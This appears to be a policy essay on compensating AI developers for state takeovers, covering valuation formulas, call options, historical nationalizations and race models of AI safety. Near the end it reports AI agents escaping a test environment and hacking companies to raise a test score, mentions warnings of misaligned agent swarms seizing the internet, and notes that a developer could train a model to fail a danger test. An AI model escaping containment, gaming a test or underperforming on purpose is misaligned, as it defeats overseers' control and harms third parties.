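Bell and Parchomovsky (2005) note in *Bargaining for Takings Compensation* that American courts award fair market value, which is less than full compensation for owners who value their property more than buyers do. They say courts accept the shortfall because nobody can measure what property is worth to its owner. A premium could make up for it, and New Hampshire once let mill builders flood their neighbours' land if they paid 150% of its value. But a developer that expected 150% would invest $132 billion in the example, which is too much even if the state could use the whole project.

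A market price also reflects the threat of a takeover. Suppose a firm would be worth V without the threat, and the state will pay a share a of the market price P on the day it takes over. Investors expect to own V if nothing happens and to receive aP if the state takes over, so

P = (1 − p)V + paP, which gives P = (1 − p)V / (1 − pa).

The state's payment depends on the firm's market price, which in turn depends on the payment investors expect. The table shows the result for a firm that would be worth $1 trillion without the threat of a takeover, if the state pays 90% of the market price.

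| Chance of a takeover | Market value before the takeover | Payment to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $989 billion | $890 billion |
| 50% | $909 billion | $818 billion |
| 90% | $526 billion | $474 billion |
| 99% | $92 billion | $83 billion |

If the state paid 90% of what the firm would be worth without the threat, the owners would get $900 billion in every row. If it paid 90% of the market price, which already reflects the threat, the 10% shortfall would grow into an almost total loss as the takeover became certain. If investors trusted the state to pay the whole market price, the price would stay at $1 trillion as long as they saw some chance that the takeover would not happen. Once they were certain of the takeover, any price would fit the formula, because the shares would be worth whatever the state paid and the state would pay whatever the shares were worth.

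The state can also lower the price by threatening other measures. Suppose officials threaten an export ban that would halve the value of a $1 trillion company, and investors think the ban is 40% likely. The price falls to $800 billion. The state could buy the company at that price, drop the threat and own a company worth $1 trillion.

American law tries to remove such effects when the state buys land. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let owners profit from a rise in prices that a federal project had caused. A 1970 law tells federal agencies to ignore any rise or fall in value that their own project causes. But that law covers land, not companies. A court valuing an AI developer would also have to work out how much of a fall in its share price came from the takeover threat, when investors had many other reasons to sell.

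### Who loses when the threat appears?

Shares change hands between the first threat and a takeover, so the state may compensate someone other than the person who lost money. Suppose a share is worth $100 without a threat and $40 if the state acts, and investors see a 10% chance of this and expect no compensation. The share then sells for $94. The legal scholar Frank Michelman argued that a buyer who paid the reduced price has no claim if the state acts, because the discount already covered the risk. Miceli and Segerson point out that the seller still lost $6 when the threat appeared.

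A credible promise to fully compensate whoever owns the share at the takeover also protects earlier sellers, because it keeps the price at $100. If the state announces the promise only after the price has fallen, recent buyers get a windfall and earlier sellers get nothing. The state could instead let owners claim the $6 when they sell. That might work for a plot of land, but for a listed company a court would have to estimate the risk of a takeover every trading day.

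### Choosing a date and a formula in France

After the Socialists won power in France in 1981, ministers had to choose a formula for valuing the companies they planned to nationalize. In September, Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that one option was to pay shareholders in state bonds redeemable after 15 to 20 years, with the amount based on the average share price over the past two years, adjusted for inflation. Another was to tie the payment to the companies' later performance. The government then proposed using the average share price over the past year. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, wanted a formula that took more than share prices into account. In October, Multinational Monitor expected most shareholders to do well out of the nationalizations.

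When compensation is based on the average share price, a longer averaging period reduces the effect of a takeover threat on what the owner receives. Suppose a share trades at 100 francs until an election, then falls to 70 and stays there until the state takes over six months later. The owner receives 85 francs with a one-year average and 92.5 with a two-year average.

Opposition senators referred France's nationalisation law to the Conseil constitutionnel, the country's constitutional court. In *Loi de nationalisation* (January 1982), the court accepted the takeovers but rejected the compensation terms, and Parliament adopted a new formula based on share prices from before the election. Using only those earlier prices removes the effect of the takeover threat on compensation, if investors weren't already expecting the government to win.

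The same formulas would work badly for a fast-growing AI developer. Anthropic's valuation more than tripled between February 2026 and the end of its first day of trading in November. If the state had taken over that day and paid the average valuation since February, the owners would have received roughly $750 billion, less than 60% of the market price. A formula for such a company has to balance the fall in recent prices caused by a takeover threat against the growth that older prices leave out.

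Tying the payment to later performance would avoid relying on the market price, and would come close to paying what the firm is worth in state hands. But the state would control that performance. It could supply its own agencies at low prices or shelve a model for safety reasons, and the former owners would bear part of the loss.

### Could the state buy control cheaply?

Full compensation would cost far less if the state could take control of a company without taking most of its value. Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares trading at $2 each. Seizing them all would cost the state about $200 million, but seizing 51% would be enough for control and would cost $102 million. Control could be even cheaper if special shares carry it.

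At Anthropic, the two special shares for the founders and the trust give control of the company but no claim on its profits. Porcaro expects a court would make the state pay something for these shares, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic then hoped to list. Other developers might be vulnerable to the same kind of takeover. For example, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI owns 26% of the company but can appoint the whole board.

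Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, so they would have to argue that the state had destroyed the shares' value. Porcaro thinks their case could be surprisingly weak, because a public benefit corporation may put its purpose ahead of profit and Anthropic warned investors that the trust might act against their interests. American law on partial losses wouldn't help them much either. Miceli and Segerson describe a landowner who said a wetlands rule had cost him $3.15 million. The Supreme Court found that he had not lost all economic use of the land, because the part he could still develop was worth $200,000. Shareholders who lost half their money would be much further from a total loss.

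The AIG rescue is a partial precedent. In 2015 a federal judge found that the government had exceeded its powers by taking almost 80% of the insurer, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have failed without the rescue. An appeals court later ruled that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim. Anthropic's shareholders would have a better argument for compensation, since their company would not have needed saving.

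Suppose the state paid $30 billion for the two control shares and its management then halved the value of the ordinary shares. Investors would lose about $650 billion, while the $30 billion would go to the trust and the founders. For investors, this would be like a takeover at 50% compensation, and at a 30% risk of takeover the firm in the square-root example would invest $72 billion instead of $100 billion. But the state would have paid only about 2% of the company's value, so having to pay would do little to stop a careless takeover. If the state ran the company as its founders would have, the shares would keep their value and investment need not fall.

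Porcaro himself says that this legal approach would be fairly novel, that courts might be sceptical of it and that a seizure may not happen soon. Shareholders would sue, and they could argue that the president needed approval from Congress, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 after Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills. A court might also put a high price on control, because a private buyer would pay a great deal to direct a $1.3 trillion company. If a judge valued control at 10% of the company, the state would owe $130 billion. At many companies, special voting shares become ordinary ones when they change hands, so seizing them might not give the state control at all.

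Even a cheap and lawful seizure could cost the state a lot later. Anthropic relies on outside investors to pay for its next models, and few would buy new shares in a company that the state had just taken over without paying its ordinary shareholders. The state might then have to pay for the computing itself.

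## Can the terms of a takeover be agreed in advance?

A court that values a developer after a takeover has to guess what the shares would have been worth without the threat of takeover. The state and the developer could avoid that guess by agreeing a call option before the developer invests. This would give the state the right to buy the firm or its shares at a set price or one calculated by an agreed formula. In theory, this can solve the hold-up problem. Britain wrote similar rights into its railway, tram and electricity laws in the nineteenth century, and the US government has acquired them over several companies since 2008.

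### How an option can protect investment

In 1991 the economists Joel Demski and David Sappington studied a firm that needed effort from both its owner and its manager. They showed that both would make the efficient effort if the owner could force the manager to buy the firm at a price fixed beforehand. A manager who had neglected the firm would then have to buy it at that price.

*Sequential Investments and Options to Own* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1998) gives the right to the buyer instead. One party owns the firm and invests first, and the other can then buy the firm at a set price. The paper's example is Arcor, a German telecoms company founded in 1997. The railway company Deutsche Bahn held 50.2% of it and had to build a cable network costing 4–5 billion marks. Its partners, led by Mannesmann, could raise their stake to 74.9% in 1999 at a price agreed at the start. A better network made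 them more likely to buy.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer invests I billion dollars in a model that will be worth 20√I billion if the developer keeps it. The state could raise the value to 30√I billion by spending $40 billion on secure facilities and military uses, but it will do so only if it owns the model. The best plan for society is for the developer to invest $225 billion and for the state to buy the model, which will then be worth $450 billion. The gain after both sides' costs is $185 billion, compared with $100 billion if the developer keeps the model.

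Now suppose a contract lets the state buy the model for $410 billion, which is the $450 billion minus the state's own spending.

| Developer invests | Value to the state after its own spending | Does the state buy? | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $384 billion | No | $83 billion |
| $225 billion | $410 billion | Yes | $185 billion |
| $300 billion | $480 billion | Yes | $110 billion |

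Under the contract, the developer does best by investing $225 billion. If it invests less, the state doesn't buy, and if it invests more, the price stays the same. The contract therefore avoids the overinvestment that full compensation can cause. Without a contract, the two sides would bargain once the model existed. If they split the gain from a sale evenly, the developer would invest only $156 billion.

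At $410 billion, the state pays everything the model is worth to it. The contract can still give the state a share of the gain by making the developer pay it a fixed sum at the start, because a fixed payment doesn't affect how much the developer invests afterwards.

### What can defeat the option

The two sides can renegotiate the price later if both gain. If the developer invested only $200 billion, the state would not pay $410 billion, but both would be better off with a sale at a lower price. If they split the gain from that sale evenly, the state would pay about $334 billion, leaving the developer $134 billion after its investment. That is less than the $185 billion it makes by investing $225 billion, so it still invests the full amount.

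Renegotiation does more harm if the state has to decide whether to buy before it spends its own $40 billion. It could then refuse to pay $410 billion and bargain the price down to $355 billion. A developer that expected this would invest $156 billion, the same as without a contract. Once the state has built its facilities, refusing to buy would waste them, so the developer can ignore the threat to refuse. Nöldeke and Schmidt therefore want the buyer to decide only after both sides have invested.

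A buyer might also threaten to do something wasteful to get a better price. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* argues for a different way of modelling such threats and finds that a buyer's option is then enough to produce efficient investment. But a government can make threats that a private buyer can't, such as an export ban.

Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, tested option contracts in a laboratory with 490 participants. One participant made an investment that benefited the other, and the pair could renegotiate. Standard theory, including Che and Hausch's model, predicts that a contract is useless in this case, but participants with option contracts had significantly stronger incentives to invest than those without a contract. People may judge fairness by the agreed price and resist changing it. The experiment is less informative about governments, because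 no participant could change the law.

An option held by the seller can work too. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt 1995) describes a contract that lets the seller decide whether to deliver and fixes the payment for each choice in advance. For compelled supply, a contract could pay a developer $5 billion a year if it gave the armed forces its model and $1 billion if it refused. The developer could still refuse, and both sides would know in advance that refusing would cost it $4 billion a year. Courts would have to be able to verify delivery, which is easier for a copy of a model than for the quality of safety work.

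A fixed price works badly when nobody can predict what the investment will produce. Nöldeke and Schmidt's result holds only if the uncertainty is small. The project in the earlier example has a 10% chance of being worth $2,000 billion and a 90% chance of being worth $50 billion, so its average value is $245 billion. If the state could buy it for $500 billion, it would buy only after a success, and the average value to the owners would fall to $95 billion. If the state instead paid 90% of the project's value at the time of purchase, and again bought only after a success, the owners' average would be $225 billion. For AI developers, a formula that follows the firm's value is therefore safer than a fixed sum.

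A government can also break the contract. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them lenient accounting rules. Congress ended them in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. An AI developer with a written option could expect money from a court, but it couldn't count on keeping the agreed terms.

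### Britain's purchase clauses

Three British laws gave public bodies a right to buy private networks.

| Law | Buyer | First date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1844 | The Treasury | After 21 years | 25 times average yearly profit over the last three years |
| Trams, 1870 | Local authorities | After 21 years | "Then value" of track, buildings and equipment |
| Electric lighting, 1882 | Local authorities | After 21 years, extended to 42 in 1888 | Value of land and equipment, with nothing for goodwill or profits |

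The 1844 Act covered only new railways, and its price was generous. The state would have paid 25 times yearly profits, while an owner who required a 5% return would value steady profits at 20 times. A company that earned less than 10% on its capital could also ask arbitrators to add something for its prospects. Parliament still authorized more than 8,000 miles of new line between 1845 and 1847, during a speculative boom known as the Railway Mania. High early returns and cheap credit did much to cause the boom, so it shows only that the purchase clause was no serious obstacle. Investors could also doubt that the state would ever buy, since a purchase needed further approval from Parliament.

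The formula would have encouraged neglect if owners had expected a purchase. A company that skipped £1,000 of maintenance in each of the three years before the purchase would have raised its price by £25,000. But a royal commission advised against buying the railways in 1867, and the state never used its right to buy them. When it nationalized them in 1948, it based compensation on stock-market prices instead.

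The tram companies had more to fear, because local councils did want to buy them. The companies argued that "then value" meant the value of a working business. In 1894 the House of Lords, Britain's highest court at the time, decided that it meant the cost of construction minus depreciation, so owners got nothing for future profits.

By then companies were deciding whether to replace horses with electric power. Suppose conversion cost £100,000 and added £12,000 a year to profits, and the owners wanted a 5% return. With seven years left, the company would convert only if it expected the council to pay at least £43,000 for the new equipment. With three years left, it would need £78,000. The closer the purchase date, the more the decision depended on the council's valuation, and before 1894 nobody knew how courts would calculate it.

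About 97% of American street railways were electric by 1902, while most British trams were still horse-drawn in the late 1890s. Many British councils converted their lines soon after taking them over. The historian John McKay, who compared tramways across Europe, partly blamed the 1870 Act for Britain's delay. But many towns disliked overhead wires, and councils could block new lines. A council that planned to buy a company also had little reason to grant it the longer term that would have made conversion worthwhile.

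The electric lighting clause mainly affected companies at the start of the 21 years rather than near the end. Companies obtained dozens of local permits in 1883 and used almost none of them. An early lighting company could expect years of losses before it had enough customers, so a 21-year limit removed many of its best years. Suppose a scheme cost £100,000, earned nothing for seven years and then made £16,000 a year. To owners who wanted an 8% return, it would be worth about £87,000 if the council bought it after 21 years for £50,000. If they could keep it for 42 years, it would be worth about £109,000, even if the plant were worthless by then.

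Companies built many more power stations after Parliament extended the period in 1888, but the technology had also improved. A bubble in electrical shares had burst in 1882, which made money hard to raise, and British gas was cheap. The historian Thomas Hughes counted the Act among the causes of Britain's lag between 1882 and 1888. The economic historian Ian Byatt put more weight on the cost of electricity compared with gas. The clause probably delayed some projects, but others would have failed without it.

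Parliament later changed the terms again. A 1908 law gave the London County Council the right to buy the capital's private electricity companies in 1931. In 1925, Parliament let most of the companies keep their businesses until 1971 and tied their dividends to lower prices. The extension removed one reason for the companies to stop building. But the state nationalized the whole industry in 1948, 23 years before the extension was due to end.

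### Golden shares in Britain and at US Steel

A golden share gives a government a veto or other control rights, with little or no claim on profits. Britain kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatized in the 1980s, mostly to stop unwanted buyers from taking them over. But in 1989 the government gave up its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar, which was due to expire at the end of 1990, so that Ford could buy the company.

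The European Court of Justice limited these rights because they discouraged investors from other member states. In 2002 it ruled against a French decree that required a minister's approval for large holdings in the oil company Elf Aquitaine but set no criteria for refusal. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport company BAA, which limited any investor to 15% of the votes and required government consent to sell certain airports. But the court accepted Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because ministers could object only to particular decisions about strategic assets, had to act within strict deadlines and had to give reasons that a court could review.

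The court's tests would also make it easier for a developer to plan for a veto, though they don't bind the United States. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports proposals for golden shares in AI that would let governments use a veto when public safety is threatened. Almost any release of a powerful model could fall under that wording, so investors would have to guess how each administration would use the veto.

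The US government took a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for $14.9 billion. The share pays no dividends. It lets the president block specified decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, moving production abroad, closing plants early and reducing the $11 billion of investment promised by 2028. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected.

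The agreement makes Nippon Steel invest more until 2028, but a veto on closures can discourage projects after that. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and has a 70% chance of being worth $1.6 billion. If it fails, the owner can close it and recover $200 million. The plant is worth $1.18 billion on average, so the company builds it. If the state made the owner keep a failed plant open and lose another $500 million, the average would fall to $970 million and the company wouldn't build it.

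### Warrants over Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Intel

A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a set price. Since 2008, the US Treasury has held warrants to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares of Fannie Mae and of Freddie Mac, at a thousandth of a cent each, until September 2028. If it did, an investor who owned 1% of Fannie Mae would be left with about 0.2%.

These warrants were part of a rescue, so earlier investors had no chance to take them into account. The government also changed the deal later, and shareholders lost more than the 79.9% in the contract implied. The companies originally owed the Treasury a 10% dividend on its preferred shares, but in 2012 the Treasury and the companies' regulator replaced this with a payment of nearly all their profits. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the regulator had not exceeded its powers. In 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612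 million for breach of an implied promise, a small sum compared with the more than $100 billion in extra payments that the change had produced.

The Intel deal came before any takeover and is closer to a state call option. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant for about 240 million more shares, roughly 5% of the company, at $20 each. The government can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundries, the factories that make chips for Intel and other companies, falls below 51%.

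Intel decides whether that happens, so it knows exactly how to avoid triggering the warrant. The cost of triggering it rises with the share price. At $50 a share, the government would gain $30 on each of the 240 million shares, or $7.2 billion, at the other shareholders' expense, so they would be better off keeping the foundries even if selling them would make Intel worth $5 billion more. Investing more in the foundries doesn't trigger the warrant, so it doesn't discourage that investment the way a capability trigger would discourage training. But the warrant doesn't stop officials from asking for a larger stake in return for some other favour.

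### A capability trigger between Microsoft and OpenAI

Two private companies have already tried a contract whose terms would change if AI reached a certain level. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology. According to Fortune (2024), those rights did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board would decide when a system qualified. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

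OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early. It paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would essentially have ended with AGI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. With annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would have saved about $10 billion a year by declaring AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too soon (Fortune, 2025).

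OpenAI and Microsoft made the trigger more concrete in 2023, according to a report by The Information quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, but the wording referred to the ability to generate them, which leaves room for dispute. A profit threshold would also make a poor trigger for a state takeover, because a model could become dangerous long before it became profitable. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

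In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would check any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, according to OpenAI (2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel confirmed AGI. The Decoder pointed out that the announcement didn't define AGI or name the panel.

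The AGI trigger lasted six more months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and receive revenue payments until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that it had. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, described another revision in July, but its main change, the end of exclusivity, was already in the April terms.

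The clause didn't stop Microsoft from investing more than $13 billion. Reuters suggests that the clause was an easy concession when AGI seemed remote. As AGI began to seem closer, both companies wanted new terms, much as London's electricity companies did before 1931. Their dispute was mostly about money, so they could settle it simply by dividing the money by date. A government that wants control of dangerous models can't replace a capability trigger with a date so easily.

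Insurers have found a better way to write triggers. Reuters describes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bonds covered. Newer bonds tend to use measurements such as wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies also often promise extra payments if regulators approve a drug by a certain date. An AI test could be just as specific. But drug companies don't choose how regulators test their products, whereas a developer that wanted its model to fail a test could train it to do badly.

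### Specimen terms for an AI developer

No AI developer appears to have signed an agreement giving a state a call option over its whole business. The table sets out terms that a listed developer and the US government could agree.

| Term | Specimen | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An independent laboratory finds that a model passes a published danger test and its safeguards fail, and the developer doesn't fix them within 60 days | A firm can build stronger models without raising its takeover risk, if it also makes them safe |
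| Deadline | The state has 90 days to buy, or the right lapses for that model | Shortens the period in which nobody can plan |
| Shares covered | All of them, including employees' shares | Stops the state from buying control cheaply and leaving other owners unpaid |
| Price | 85% of the average share price in the three months before the first public sign of a takeover, adjusted for later changes in comparable companies | Protects most of the gain from investing |
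| Payment | Cash, or government bonds at their market value, within 30 days | Prevents a hidden cut in the price |
| Contracts | The company keeps its computing contracts, and the state guarantees those signed at least six months before the trigger | Lets suppliers and lenders offer normal terms |
| Accidents | The state holds back 10% of the price for three years to pay for harm caused by earlier decisions | Keeps owners interested in safety |
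| Other measures | If the state bans sales or compels supply for more than 60 days, the owners can make it buy at the same price | Discourages the state from using unpaid measures instead |

Under these terms, the firm in the square-root example would invest about $91 billion at a 30% risk of takeover, compared with $49 billion if it expected no compensation. It would invest $72 billion even if a takeover were certain. A developer that already fears seizure without compensation might therefore accept the option, although signing it could make a takeover more likely. If the owners saw only a 50% chance that a later government would honour the price, and expected no compensation otherwise, the firm would invest $68 billion at a 30% risk of takeover.

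The price formula works best when the threat affects only one company. Suppose a developer's shares averaged $100 before the first report of a takeover, and the shares of comparable companies then rose by 20%. The owners would get $102 a share, even if the threat had pushed the developer's own price down to $70. But if the state threatened every AI developer at once, all their shares would fall and the adjustment would cut the payment. An index of chipmakers and cloud companies would be less exposed, but it would be an imperfect substitute because their profits also depend on AI.

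The payment term matters because a government could pay the agreed price in bonds worth less than their face value. A 15-year bond that pays 2% a year is worth about $73 per $100 of face value when investors require 4.5%. If the owners had to accept such bonds at face value, a promised 85% would be worth about 62%.

The accident term would restore the incentive to run the $10 million of tests in the earlier safety example, as long as the accident happened within three years and cost less than the sum held back. It would do little to encourage research whose benefits take longer to appear. A longer holdback would cover more of that research, but owners would value the delayed money less. The six-month limit on guarantees stops a developer from signing huge computing contracts just before a takeover and leaving taxpayers responsible for them.

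The government would probably object most to the owners' right to sell, which resembles the option in Demski and Sappington's model. At Anthropic's first-day market value of $1.3 trillion, the government would have to pay about $1.1 trillion, or 85%. To avoid paying that much, an official might leave a dangerous model on sale rather than ban it. The contract could instead require the government to pay owners only for the profits they lost during the ban. This would cost much less, but a court would have to estimate how much the banned model would have earned.

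## Would lower investment in AI make it safer?

Compensation rules and option contracts are meant to restore the investment that a takeover threat discourages. That is worth doing only if more investment in AI is good for society. In 2026, many of the people who build AI models said their industry was moving too fast. If they are right, a threat that slows a developer down could benefit society.

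### When a threat works like a tax

In the square-root example, an investment of $100 billion is best for society only if the project harms nobody outside the firm. Suppose each dollar invested causes 43 cents of expected harm to other people, which the firm doesn't pay for. The best investment for society is then $49 billion, which is what the firm chooses when it faces a 30% chance of a takeover without compensation. After subtracting the harm, society gains $70 billion on average with the threat and $57 billion without it. The threat has the same effect on investment as a tax of 43 cents on the dollar.

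If the harm is smaller, the threat of a takeover can cut investment too much. Society does equally well with or without the threat when the harm is about 18 cents per dollar, and better without the threat when the harm is lower.

Nobody knows whether the expected harm from AI development exceeds 18 cents per dollar invested. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $100 billion project would reach the 18-cent threshold if it raised the chance of a $300 billion attack by about six percentage points, or the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by about 0.18 points.

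AI may also bring benefits that developers can't charge for, which would offset some of the harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, warns that slowing AI would harm medicine, economic growth and national security. If patients would gain far more from a cure than the developer could earn, private investment could be too low even without the threat of a takeover.

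### Slower models, or slower safety work too?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate. The threshold represents progress in alignment research or society's preparedness. Suppose the leading firm's capability starts at the threshold and grows by 1 unit a year, while the threshold rises by 0.6. After two years, the firm's capability is 0.8 units above the safe level. If a takeover threat slows its growth to 0.7 units a year, the excess after two years is only 0.2 units.

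This works because the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. But developers do much of the safety research, and an owner threatened with a takeover has less reason to fund research whose benefits would come only after the state takes over. If the threat also slowed the threshold's rise to 0.3 units a year, the gap after two years would again be 0.8, and society would have weaker models with no gain in safety. The owners might also release their existing models sooner.

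Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models of that time. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. His argument depends on developers using the time for alignment, and a takeover threat gives them no reason to do so.

Universities, government institutes and nonprofits also do safety research, and they would continue while a threatened developer slowed down. The threat of takeover could still make AI safer if their work mattered enough. But much of that research requires access to the newest models, which developers control.

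A takeover could also undo the slowdown that the threat of one had caused. President Trump believes that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A government that wants to win at AI might spend more on a developer than its private owners had.

### What a rival does

A threat to one firm can lead its rivals to invest more. Suppose that firms A and B sell AI services in the same market, and that every dollar either of them invests brings in

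4 − (A + B)/100

dollars, where A and B are their investments in billions. The return falls as total investment rises because the firms compete for the same customers. Without a threat, each firm invests $100 billion and earns $2 for every dollar. The table shows what happens if a firm faces a 30% chance of a takeover without compensation.

| Who faces the threat | A invests | B invests | Total |
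|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $100 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Only A | $71 billion | $114 billion | $186 billion |
| Only A, and B can't buy more chips | $79 billion | $100 billion | $179 billion |
| Both | $86 billion | $86 billion | $171 billion |

When only A faces the threat, it cuts its spending by 29%. B replaces half of that cut because the market has more room, so total investment falls by only 7%. If B's spending were more than twice as dangerous per dollar as A's, total risk would rise despite the lower investment. This could happen if the state threatened the more careful firm, as the Pentagon arguably did with Anthropic in February 2026.

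A rival doesn't always expand, though. Suppose the two firms compete for a single prize of $400 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Without a threat, they again invest $100 billion each. If the state would take the prize 30% of the time when A wins, A invests $68 billion and B invests $97 billion. B spends slightly less because it has a weaker opponent. A threat to one firm is therefore more likely to shift investment to its rivals if the firms share a market than if they race for one decisive breakthrough.

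Chinese developers could be the rival that expands. In *America First*, mtslive writes that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow down alone. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to end Western dominance. Thezvi estimates a larger American lead than Amodei does. If these three writers are right, and China can't get enough advanced chips, its developers are in B's position in the third row of the table. Amodei wants to keep them there. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and protection against model theft and against training a competitor on a model's outputs without permission.

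But a takeover threat could last for years and would most discourage investment in data centres and power plants, so the American lead could shrink or disappear over five years even if China gained little in the first.

### What race models assume

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 in a disaster. The parameter e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

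If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

s = μ / (en),

or full safety if that is more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of a disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A government that merged five developers into two would therefore make this race much safer.

The teams in this model don't choose how much to invest, and one of them always builds the AI, so lower investment can't postpone the danger. It can increase the danger if it shrinks the leader's lead. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If fear of a capability trigger made it hold back until its lead was only 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.1.

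Armstrong and colleagues don't consider takeovers, but their model can include one if the winner expects to keep only 70% of its prize. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the safety level then rises from 0.4 to 0.7, because a team gains less by beating a rival whose success it would also value. With e = 1, the safety level stays at 0.2, because teams that care only about winning have 30% less to gain by cutting corners but also 30% less to lose in a disaster.

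Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the opposite result in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when their capabilities are hidden. Firms in the newer model can change speed over time in response to each other, but a firm can't reward a rival's restraint if it can't see that restraint.

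Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, considers the effects of having a single Western project to build AGI (AI with roughly human-level general abilities). Western companies would have less reason to race each other, but the effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would let the United States go more slowly later, but China might pool its own in response, and a larger bureaucracy might slow the American project. Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power.

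That comparison leaves out what companies do while they wait for the single project to begin. If several years of takeover threats had reduced their investment, the project would start with less computing power and a shorter lead, and so would face more pressure to race. Forethought says it would change its mind given proof, for example, that regulation can't restrain racing between Western companies or that China lacks the chips to speed up.

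### The 2026 debate about pacing

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

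The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but did not request a pause itself. Its reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The Center for American Progress noted that the letter did not define the tools.

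Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He wanted independent evaluators placed inside AI companies first. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Some of this needs government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

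Trump called the industry's warnings "a hoax" and promised on 29 September to "never stifle" the technology, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He has also argued that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*). The government had already used that power to delay models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). These measures delayed sales but didn't stop anyone from training a stronger model.

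David Sacks replied to Amodei that a company worried about its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. In the two-firm example, he is partly right, because total investment would fall by $14 billion if A voluntarily cut its own to $71 billion. But A's profit would fall from $100 billion to $82 billion while B's rose to $131 billion, and few shareholders would accept that for long.

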